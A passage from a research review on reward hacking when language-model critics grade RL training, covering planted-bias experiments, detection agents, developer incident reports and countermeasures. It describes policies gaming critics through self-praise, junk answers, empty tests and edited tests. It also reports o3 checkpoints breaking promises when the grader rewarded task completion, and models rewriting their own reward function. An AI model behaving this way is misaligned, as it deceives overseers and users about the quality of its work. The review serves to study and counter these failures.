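| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

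Training with the weakest critics left the policy almost unable to solve the problems while the critics accepted everything, but accuracy held steady with the best critic. Across all 12 pairings of policy and critic, the more accurate critics ended up accepting fewer wrong answers (rank correlation −0.69). Larger critics did better within a model family, but critics of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families varied a lot, so size is only a rough guide to how well a critic will do.

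Even the best critic mostly prevented harm rather than improving accuracy. None of the 12 pairings raised average accuracy by more than four percentage points at any stage. When the answer key supplied the reward, the larger policy gained about 5 points and the smaller one gained nothing measurable, so the critics only partly explain the small gains. The errors the best critic missed were subtle. In one, the policy worked out every earlier step correctly and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

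On open-ended tasks, the benefit of a stronger critic varies. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained each of two small Qwen policies once with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen critic and once with GPT-OSS-20B, then had GPT-OSS-120B regrade them. The stronger critic raised the weaker policy's HealthBench score from 14.0 to 15.8 but left the other almost unchanged, at 26.0 and 26.1. These differences could slightly overstate the benefit of GPT-OSS-20B, because it comes from the same model family as the reference judge. *QUBRIC* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter critic trained policies about as well as one with 235 billion parameters or a leading commercial model, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the results separately. Extra general ability may add little once a critic applies a rubric reliably.

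More accurate verdicts don't always produce a better policy. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering true or false, its verdicts became less accurate in all four settings they tested. Yet the policies trained on its ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings produce fewer ties and so give GRPO more to learn from. Having the critic give its verdict before its explanation led to the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons.

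Drawing on the wider literature, Gupta and Joshi similarly argue that a critic's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of its robustness during training, and that the frequency of an error matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce it. A rare error that any output can trigger is more dangerous than a common one that depends on the prompt. This would explain why the direct critics with agreement near 90 failed so badly.

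How quickly a policy finds such an error also depends on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the critic accepted. Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one run per configuration. The rise in exploitation under the weak critic appeared in two domains and at three policy sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but a second run could easily change the 65% figure or the step at which the policy peaked.

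## Controlled experiments with planted biases and beliefs

Researchers can plant a known flaw, count how often the policy exploits it, and compare the run with an otherwise identical one without the flaw. This removes much of the uncertainty that remains after regrading an ordinary training run, when researchers still don't know the true quality of the outputs, which of the critic's biases the policy is exploiting, or exactly when the exploitation began.

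### A clean score plus a bonus

Wang and colleagues, who model a critic's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, turned that sum into an experiment. In a normal run only the total is visible. Their environment, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), keeps the parts separate by using two critics. One grades each output against the prompt's rubric, and the other checks only whether the output has a chosen feature. The policy's reward is

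$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where *b* is 1 if the output has the feature and 0 if not, and *α* is the size of the bonus. In the main experiments *α* was 0.5, which is a lot when clean scores run from 0 to 1. A discharge letter with a clean score of 0.4 and the favoured feature would earn 0.9, more than a letter with a clean score of 0.8 and no such feature.

Wang and colleagues planted one of four preferences in each run: certain words (such as "empower" on one dataset and the closing phrase "feel free" on the other), a rigid three-part format, a blessing or reassuring sign-off, or self-praise, such as a closing remark that the reply meets the user's needs. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO and used Qwen3.5-27B for both critics. The prompts came from HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instructions with checkable constraints. Testing each preference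 on both datasets took eight runs, and each dataset also had one run without a bonus.

The "clean" critic lacks the planted bias but may have others. Two of the researchers graded outputs from 24 sampled steps by hand, and their scores differed from the critic's by 0.095 on average. This is fairly close, but an average doesn't show whether the critic became more generous as the policy changed.

### Dating the onset

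CHERRL defines the onset of hacking using two signals. The first is the *reward gap*, the average difference between the biased and clean scores at a given step. Since the bonus is either 0 or 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means 20% of the outputs have the feature. The second is the share of outputs scoring 0.99 or more that contain the feature, as detected by simple pattern-matching rules. Wang and colleagues smooth both signals over five steps and find the first step at which both reach their thresholds. They try 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%, and take the most common result as the onset.

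Neither signal depends on the clean score stalling or falling, so the onset marks only when the policy starts collecting the bonus regularly. The clean score is a separate measure of whether quality suffered. In six of the eight runs, the biased reward kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. The policy never exploited the preference for blessings on VerInstruct or for the three-part format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect these features were too rare in such answers for the policy to discover them in time.

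The last column below gives the score on a related benchmark after training. For VerInstruct, the benchmark is IFBench, a test of instruction following, and for the other runs it is HealthBench itself. Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench.

| Training data | Favoured feature | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
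| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | No bonus | – | – | 33.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Blessing tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | No bonus | – | – | 47.4 |

Every hacked policy did worse than the one trained without a bonus, and four of the six did worse than the untrained model. Self-praise appeared last on both datasets but reduced performance the most. The HealthBench runs with favoured words and tone lost less performance, possibly because a policy that adds "feel free to ask" can still give sound medical advice.

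A general benchmark would not have revealed some of this damage. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus and 10.3 for the untrained model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model grading Arena-Hard rewards some of the same habits. But the self-praising HealthBench policy scored only 8.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 10.6 for the HealthBench policy trained without a bonus.

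### Why the policy finds some biases sooner

The odds ratio in the table measures whether a feature tends to occur in good outputs. An output counts as good if its clean score is above 0.5. The odds of a feature are the number of outputs that have it divided by the number that don't, and the ratio is

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{\text{odds of the feature among good outputs}}{\text{odds of the feature among all other outputs}}$$

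Suppose 20 of 100 good letters and 10 of 100 bad ones end with a blessing. The odds ratio is then (20/80)/(10/90), or 2.25. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means the feature occurs more often in bad outputs.

Wang and colleagues calculated the ratio from the first 60 steps of each run, before any hacking had begun. On both datasets, hacking began earlier in runs with a higher ratio. They attribute this to training reinforcing everything in a successful output, including incidental features. If a feature appears mostly in poor outputs, as self-praise did, ordinary training discourages it, and the bonus has to overcome that effect.

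The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on six runs, and most of the ratios are close to 1. The ratios also depend on the period measured. For the three-part format, the ratio was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60. The clearest contrast is between self-praise and everything else. Raising the size of the bonus, *α*, from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for favoured words on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70.

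Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested the same mechanism more directly by planting the association in the policy. They fine-tuned a Qwen model so that, for prompts containing "can you", its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without "AI" higher 79.4% of the time. Yet training raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%.

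The keyword spread partly because the reward model learned to reward the keyword itself. A prompted critic would not do this, because it doesn't learn from the policy's outputs. But the keyword also spread when Hahm and colleagues used best-of-*n* with outside reward models that had no such bias, since picking the better answers also picked the ones that mentioned "AI". When they removed the link between the keyword and quality, the keyword did not spread. The planted link was far stronger than most natural ones, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works but not how large its effect usually is.

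### Why the format bias spread slowly

Once hacking began, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in almost every CHERRL run. The exception was the three-part format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs. Favoured words on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in under 30 steps.

Wang and colleagues think the format is harder for a small model to produce. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature 300 times, it produced the words 100% of the time, the tone 98.7%, self-praise 95% and the format 66%. A larger bonus didn't help, since going from 20% to 30% took about as long at *α* = 1.0 as at 0.3. Difficulty is probably only part of the explanation, because a model that can produce the format 66% of the time when asked should have little trouble reaching 30%. A rigid structure may also conflict with the constraints in many VerInstruct prompts.

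### An agent that reads the training logs

A developer with an ordinary critic has logs of prompts, outputs and rewards but no separate clean score. Wang and colleagues built a Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) to find the onset of reward hacking from these logs alone. The agent is a language model that can read outputs from any step, run statistics and Python code, and keep a list of hypotheses. In a typical successful search, it compares early and late outputs, finds a suspicious pattern, measures how common the pattern is at several steps, and then examines more closely the steps around the point where it becomes more common.

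They used the six hacked runs to compare it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that read three outputs and their reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Detector | Total error over six runs, in steps | Distance outside the onset ranges | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
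| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 (three runs) | 172 (three runs) | 3 |

The best version was within 16 steps of the onset in five of the six runs. In the format run, it was 82 steps late but still within the wide range of plausible onsets. It cost about five cents per run. Much of its advantage seems to come from how it searches, because the same Qwen model did worse inside Claude Code. Giving the fixed monitor the rewards as well as the outputs did not reduce the number of runs it missed.

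The agent was better at identifying when the hacking happened than at describing what it was. One version described the blessing run as "verbosity inflation" and the HealthBench self-praise run as a "format template", so a developer would still need to read the outputs before changing the critic. The comparison left out the two runs without hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. All the searches took place after training, when the agent could compare early outputs with fully hacked ones, so spotting the first signs during a run is presumably harder.

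### From planted biases to real ones

CHERRL cannot show how common or how large such biases are in real critics, because the researchers chose both. Few real critics are likely to add half the maximum score for one word. Each run also had only one planted bias, while a real critic may have dozens that compete with or strengthen one another.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, reversed the design by planting habits in the policy and leaving the critics' flaws unchanged. Their critics compared answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer, so an exact checker could establish whether each answer was correct. Some critics accepted obviously invalid answers, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct. These flaws varied greatly even between related models. Qwen3.6-35B accepted the brace as a correct answer on 84.7%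 of 471 problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% and almost no other invalid answers.

Lyu and colleagues predict which flaw a policy will exploit first from its *exposure*, the number of times per step that the policy can expect to earn a reward from it:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

*N* is the number of outputs per step (256 in these runs), *p* is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the critic wrongly accepts it. A pattern that makes up 4% of outputs and that the critic accepts 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. A pattern that the critic always accepts but that makes up only 0.3% of outputs earns less than one.

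"Reward from a Language Model Critic" describes experiments in which a small Qwen model was fine-tuned to produce 14 junk patterns at different rates. There were 36 training runs, including three without planted habits. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of them, and the first pattern it exploited always had the highest exposure. Predicting that pattern from the critic's error rate alone would have been correct in 6 of the 12 runs, and from the policy's habits alone in 2. In six more runs with only two planted patterns each, predictions recorded before training were all correct.

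Without planted habits, the base model wrote one of the junk patterns in 19 of 174,760 answers, and the three runs without planted habits showed no exploitation in 300 steps. This supports the suspicion that the two unhacked CHERRL runs involved features the policy rarely produced. A test of the critic alone can therefore make a flaw look more urgent than it is for a particular policy. But a rare pattern is safe only for a while, because longer training gives the policy more chances to produce it.

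Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The critics accepted about a fifth of the early answers to these problems, compared with nearly two-thirds on easy ones, so an accepted junk answer was often the only rewarded output in its group. GRPO gave it about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on an easy problem. A critic may thus be most dangerous where the policy is least likely to earn reward legitimately.

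These runs give some idea of how several flaws interact. Each junk pattern replaced the whole answer, so the patterns competed, and one usually took over. In six runs a second pattern spread later, and each time the critics accepted it more often than the first. Early on, the flaw the policy encounters most often has the advantage, but once most outputs exploit it, the policy gains by switching to one that works more reliably. Flaws in open-ended critics may interact differently, because a blessing, a confident tone and a long list can all appear in the same letter and earn credit together.

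### Habits that spread beyond the training task

A policy may also use a trick in situations unlike the ones where it learned it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that accepted any program whose own test function ran without an error. The policy learned to write tests that checked nothing. Under the system prompt used in training (the instructions placed before a user's request), it submitted a wrong solution with an empty test 49.8% of the time. Under a system prompt that forbade such hacking, the rate was 53.6%, so the prohibition made no clear difference.

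Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on written examples of four behaviours. One was mentioning goblins, after an incident at OpenAI. Another was reward hacking, with examples drawn partly from *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a study of how learning to hack harmless tasks can lead to wider misbehaviour. After training on the reward-hacking examples with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B hacked 69.0% of new coding tasks under that prompt and 69.5% under other prompts.

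Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits stayed more confined to their training prompt when that prompt moved the model's internal activations further from their default state (average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama). A bad habit is therefore likely to spread furthest when a developer trains a general assistant under a plain prompt.

A more extreme case is a model that interferes with its own reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that became progressively easier to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to do so. This happened in fewer than 1% of tests, and further training against gaming did not eliminate it. The review cautions that such a carefully staged series of tasks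 may not arise naturally.

### Planting a belief about the grader

None of these results shows that a policy has any idea of a grader. A CHERRL policy could add "feel free" to every answer simply because training reinforced it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, study a different tendency, *reward-seeking*, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly well as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell the difference, the researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI planted beliefs that set the two against each other:

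1. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos and transcripts about a world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents.
3. They fine-tune a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

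If *f* is one of the two behaviours, the *grader gap* is

$$\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{other wants not-}f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{other wants } f)$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the second party's. The second party is necessary because a model told only that graders like a certain style may infer that users like it too. The documents describe what each party wants but never how an AI model behaves, so the model has no example to copy.

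The first tests used trivial points of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither choice was better. Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps changed less when the documents described a conflict between two of these other parties. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

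They then tested a more consequential choice, whether to keep a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

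| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% rate was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any documents, so the planted belief did not create the dishonesty. When the late checkpoint believed that honesty would earn reward, it broke its promise only 9% of the time, even though its leaders supposedly wanted the task finished. A second test, on falsifying official reports, showed the same widening gap. An honesty test could therefore give a misleadingly good result if the model can tell that the test rewards honesty.

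Training that rewards hacking seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained two models on coding tasks where they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On one point of style, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. The planted documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest the models had learned something more general than how to edit tests.

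The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example that needed no planted belief. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run, and fine-tuning on the documents could have changed the models in other ways. The method also needed a lot of adjustment to work reliably, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that the model had not absorbed the documents. The graders in the documents scored code automatically, and their preferences are easier to describe than a critic's preferences in prose. A policy trained to write plain discharge letters might therefore learn much less about its grader than o3 did. However,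 the small Llama model that praised its own refusals had learned to write for a judge without any coding tasks.

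## What developers have reported from their own training

Developers who train a product usually discover a flaw through its effects, unlike the researchers in the planted-bias experiments, who knew the flaw in advance. Some developers have published what they found. Their accounts cover much larger models than those experiments did and, in some cases, real users. But the accounts rarely include a comparison run without the suspected cause. The developers also worked out most causes afterwards and chose which failures to publish.

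### OpenAI's goblins

The most detailed of these accounts is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Because a single "little goblin" in an answer can be charming, the increase did not look alarming at the time.

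Mentions of "goblin" rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the instructions for one called "Nerdy" asked for enthusiasm about science and playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, so the word was about 78 times as common per response as elsewhere. The instructions alone could explain some of this, because a model told to be playful will probably use more odd metaphors.

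OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks lead to both goblins and high scores. But the outputs that mentioned goblins may still have been more playful in other ways, and the word may have spread partly because it appeared in better answers, as "AI" did in the experiments by Hahm and colleagues.

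OpenAI mentions only a "reward signal", which could have come from a prompted critic, a trained reward model or something else. The case is good evidence about rewarding style in general, but not direct evidence about critics. Still, a critic that grades one output at a time could easily cause the same problem. Rewarding each goblin as a playful touch may be reasonable, and the problem becomes visible only when someone reads many answers and finds goblins in all of them.

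The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only to outputs written under the Nerdy instructions, but when it tracked mentions over training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI suspects that a feedback loop then carried the habit further:

1. The reward favours playful answers, and some of these mention goblins.
2. The model mentions goblins more often in the outputs it writes during training.
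3. Some of those outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers.
4. The model trained on these examples uses the word even more readily, with or without the original reward.

There is some evidence for this loop. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the original reward may also have contributed directly.

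OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, and employees who tested it in Codex immediately noticed that it mentioned goblins. OpenAI then added an instruction to suppress the mentions. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less after OpenAI retired the personality, but this mainly confirms that the Nerdy instructions prompted many of the mentions. To measure how much the reward contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same model again without that reward, and it reports no such run.

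### Praise for the question and the answer

Other developers do state that a language model supplied the reward. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write with more feeling and less of the usual AI tone. The researchers, from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, assembled over 10,000 rubrics written by people, models or both.

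In early runs that focused on a few skills, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. Huang and colleagues examined the outputs with unusually high rewards for recurring patterns. They built a defence against two of these patterns, opening with praise for the user's question and praising one's own answer, for example by calling it well structured and comprehensive. In later stages of training, any answer that did either scored zero, whatever its other merits.

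Huang and colleagues call the check a deterministic filter, but the version they print is a prompt for a language model, so it can make mistakes like any other critic. They report that it prevented the "catastrophic reward spikes" that had made further training useless, and allowed longer runs. They don't report how common the praise was before or after, or compare the results with a run that differed only in the check.

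The finished model gained 5.2 points on average over seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, but it lost 1.9 points on IFEval. Weng and colleagues also found that it did worse than the original model on IFEval and IFBench. Programs check the constraints in these two tests, so the losses can't be due to a grader's taste. When Huang and colleagues had trained only on creativity and empathy rubrics, the IFEval score fell by 5.9 points. They reduced this loss by training on instruction following first and on creative tasks afterwards.

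One of their printed examples suggests a problem that the check would not catch. Their rubric for "plain narrative" specifies short, plain sentences, concrete details and restrained emotion, and counts any hint of artificiality as a significant failure. When a user asked the trained model when it had felt most alive, it described a solo trek in the Swiss Alps. "My body was a symphony of ache", it wrote, and the mountain was "a companion in the act of becoming". Huang and colleagues describe the resulting style as generally plain, but this sounds closer to the pseudo-literary text that OpenAI's models overrated in Heilig's tests. The model also invented the trek, whereas before training it had said that it doesn't have such experiences. The rubric includes authenticity but not truth, which is a specification gap if a user takes the story literally. This is only one example, and the critic's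 score for it is unknown.

A month earlier, the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) had described rules against almost the same two tricks. Kimi K2 is the Chinese company Moonshot AI's model with about a trillion parameters. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 acted as its own critic, comparing its outputs in pairs. It used general criteria, such as clarity and an objective tone, and criteria that people had written for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot added two rules to prevent reward hacking. An answer must not begin by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good or how it fulfilled the request. For instruction-following tasks, a separate "hack-check layer" checked for false claims of compliance.

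Moonshot does not report how often K2 used these tricks, but it acknowledges that the critic may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous, because the rules also penalise disclaimers and hedging. Neither rule, as printed, mentions hedging, so the critic may have applied the ban on self-assessment broadly. Either way, a rule against one exploit seems to have created an incentive for overconfidence. In an extreme case from *ImpossibleRubrics*, a made-up probability received full marks under a rubric that required an unhedged number.

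In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, answers grew much longer and contained more false claims. Two other parts of K2's training address these problems. Moonshot set a maximum length for each type of task and penalised answers that exceeded it. It also trained a judge to find sentences that make factual claims unsupported by the context, and used this judge as a reward.

In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open-source models on a public leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind user votes. These votes are independent of K2's own critic, which makes them better evidence than most benchmark scores. But there is no version of K2 trained without the critic to compare it with, and voters may also prefer a confident answer to a suitably cautious one.

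Other teams have seen the same trick in their own training. The *AdvancedIF* policy wrote long evaluations of its own answers, and a policy in *OPD Before RL* (2026) increasingly added claims of satisfying its rubric to answers that lacked the requested content. The second team flagged such claims by matching keywords, then had a Qwen model regrade the flagged answers with instructions not to reward the claims alone. After 600 steps of one of their runs, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts. On those prompts, only other reward terms, such as length penalties, could still give the answers different scores.

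These teams used different data and, in most cases, different models, which partly makes up for the lack of control groups. But their reports are surprising given the CHERRL experiments, where self-praise was the last habit to appear. Real critics may reward self-praise more readily than expected, or developers may have trained for longer. Self-praise may also dominate the reports because it is easier to notice in a few outputs than, for example, medical advice that has become slightly too confident.

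### Critics that repeated themselves

Developers also train critics with reinforcement learning, and critics can hack their rewards too. A critic that picks the better of two answers can be right for a bad reason, since a guess is right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) found in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques. They therefore gave their critic a second reward for making the same points as a human reviewer.

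The developers first rewarded the critic for recall, the share of the human's points that the critic also makes. Recall doesn't penalize extra points, so the critic learned to write far too many. Its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

The researchers then switched to F1, which also counts precision, here the share of the critic's points that match the human's:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

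This worked better at first. In longer runs, however, the critic began writing extremely long critiques that repeated the same points. The reward for matching the human rose while the reward for choosing the right answer fell.

A critic could raise its reward by repeating a point. Suppose the human makes two points and the critic makes four, one of which matches. Precision is 1/4 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 0.33. If the critic repeats the matching point three more times, and the model comparing the critiques counts every copy, precision rises to 4/7 and F1 to 0.53. In the reward that Wang and colleagues describe, any F1 above 0.5 earns the full bonus, so the critic would earn it without adding anything useful.

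Wang and colleagues fixed this by instructing the comparing model to check for repeated arguments first. Their final reward also gives the bonus only when the critic has chosen the right answer. This limits the damage, but a critic can still raise its reward by trading accuracy for the bonus. Suppose a correct choice is worth 1 and the bonus adds another 1. A critic that is right 75% of the time and gets the bonus on 40% of its correct choices averages 1.05. If its accuracy falls to 70% but it gets the bonus on 90% of its correct choices, its average rises to 1.33.

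Averaged over four judges, a policy trained with one of the finished critics won 52.3% of comparisons with a policy whose critic had learned only from correct choices, and lost 39.4%. Its answers were also shorter. This comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the instruction about repetition contributed.

Unlike OpenAI with the goblins, the Alibaba researchers could see the hacking in their training curves. They had human labels for the better answer in each pair, so they could tell that the rate of correct choices was falling.

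### A joke for GPT-4.1

Humour has no answer key at all. *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment with Qwen3-8B as the policy and GPT-4.1 as the critic. The experimenters trained with GRPO and tried three versions of the reward:

| What GPT-4.1 had to judge | What the policy wrote |
|---|---|
| How funny the joke is, from 1 to 5 | Classic jokes, over and over |
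| A detailed rubric that included originality | Absurdities, often with a "bonus joke" at the end |
| How funny the joke is, taking originality into account | Jokes about people scammed by the devil and, after a restart from an earlier checkpoint, a rambling story |

The first result came mainly from a gap in the specification, because an old joke can be funny and the question didn't require a new one. The second reward closed that gap but weighted originality so heavily that strange jokes scored well. One joke with a tiny alien spaceship in it received 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 out of 10 for originality. Under the third reward, the joke that eventually won involved a cat, a laser pointer, portals to a "Realm of Snacks" and mice that form a union. The reward curves for the second and third versions rose nicely, but the experimenters concluded that the policy had simply learned what "garbage"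 GPT-4.1 scores highly.

They reached this conclusion by reading the jokes, and the post includes no systematic human ratings. Most readers who commented seem to have agreed with them, but regrading with another model gave inconsistent results. One reader asked Claude to rate the winning joke and got 6 out of 10. When the reader added that Claude would see many jokes, some good and some bad, and should be completely honest, the rating fell to 3. Another reader who tried to repeat this got 7. A reference judge for humour can therefore depend on the wording of its instructions as much as the critic does.

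A follow-up in the comments rewarded the *least* funny joke instead. One policy wrote a question about a coffee bean, many lines of gibberish, and a note claiming that the joke was unfunny because of its stale "To get to the other side" punchline. The joke had no such punchline, but OpenAI's o4-mini gave it 10 out of 10 for unfunniness. The score may be fair, since gibberish isn't funny, but the note is another case of a policy writing an assessment of its own output for the critic to read.

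Which exploits appear probably depends on the set-up. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* describes a loose reproduction that produced "pretty different looking jokes". The task was to write jokes on a given topic in under 280 characters, which leaves little room for a rambling story. The reproduction also used OpenAI's training service, so the policy was different.

### Critics in production

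Laboratories now use such critics on a much larger scale. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Moonshot extended them from conversation to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce finished work. The critics supplement rewards that programs can verify by assessing qualities such as helpfulness, the right level of detail and visual appeal. To limit reward hacking, Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task. This should make it harder for a policy to exploit the gaps in one rubric, but it may not help against a trick that works on the critic whichever rubric it uses, such as self-praise. Moonshot's description of these critics includes no incidents of reward hacking and no measurements of how well the alternative rubrics work.

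*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on the Ling 2.0 family of models, describes a reward system that handles up to 40,000 requests at once. Some requests go to programs and simulated environments, and others go to language model critics. For subjective tasks, the system compares outputs within a group and applies a set of rubrics called RubriX. It completes more than 99.9% of requests, but this figure doesn't measure whether the critics' verdicts are right.

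These reports cannot show how common reward hacking is in production. A developer that mentions a countermeasure has presumably seen the problem or expects it, but one that reports no exploit may have had none, missed one or decided not to publish it. Companies also have more reason to describe a failure they have fixed, especially one as harmless as the goblins, than one that still affects a product they sell.

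## Trials of countermeasures

Developers such as Moonshot describe their defences but rarely report what happens without them. Several research groups have compared results with and without defences. The simplest defence they tested changes neither the rubric nor the critic.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* starts with a training run without countermeasures, which clearly shows the reward hacking. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the critic. Every 20 steps, the policy answered the 1,000 prompts in HealthBench's hard subset, and GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each graded the answers against the physicians' rubrics. Sonnet costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini and was not used to compute the reward.

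Both scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In science, the researchers tested the policy on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, and Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak of 67.5% within 600 steps. By then every science answer reached the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

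The researchers partly blame the fact that the rubric never changes. Generic criteria such as "well-organized" appear in many rubrics, so a policy that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary can collect the same points on every prompt at every step. Their remedy makes those points unreliable:

1. At each training step, a program randomly picks a share of the prompt's criteria to ignore, usually 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three.
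2. The critic grades every output on the whole rubric as usual.
3. The program calculates the reward from the remaining criteria only.
4. When the prompt comes up again, the program makes a new random choice.

This needs no extra calls to the critic, and all tests still use the full rubric.

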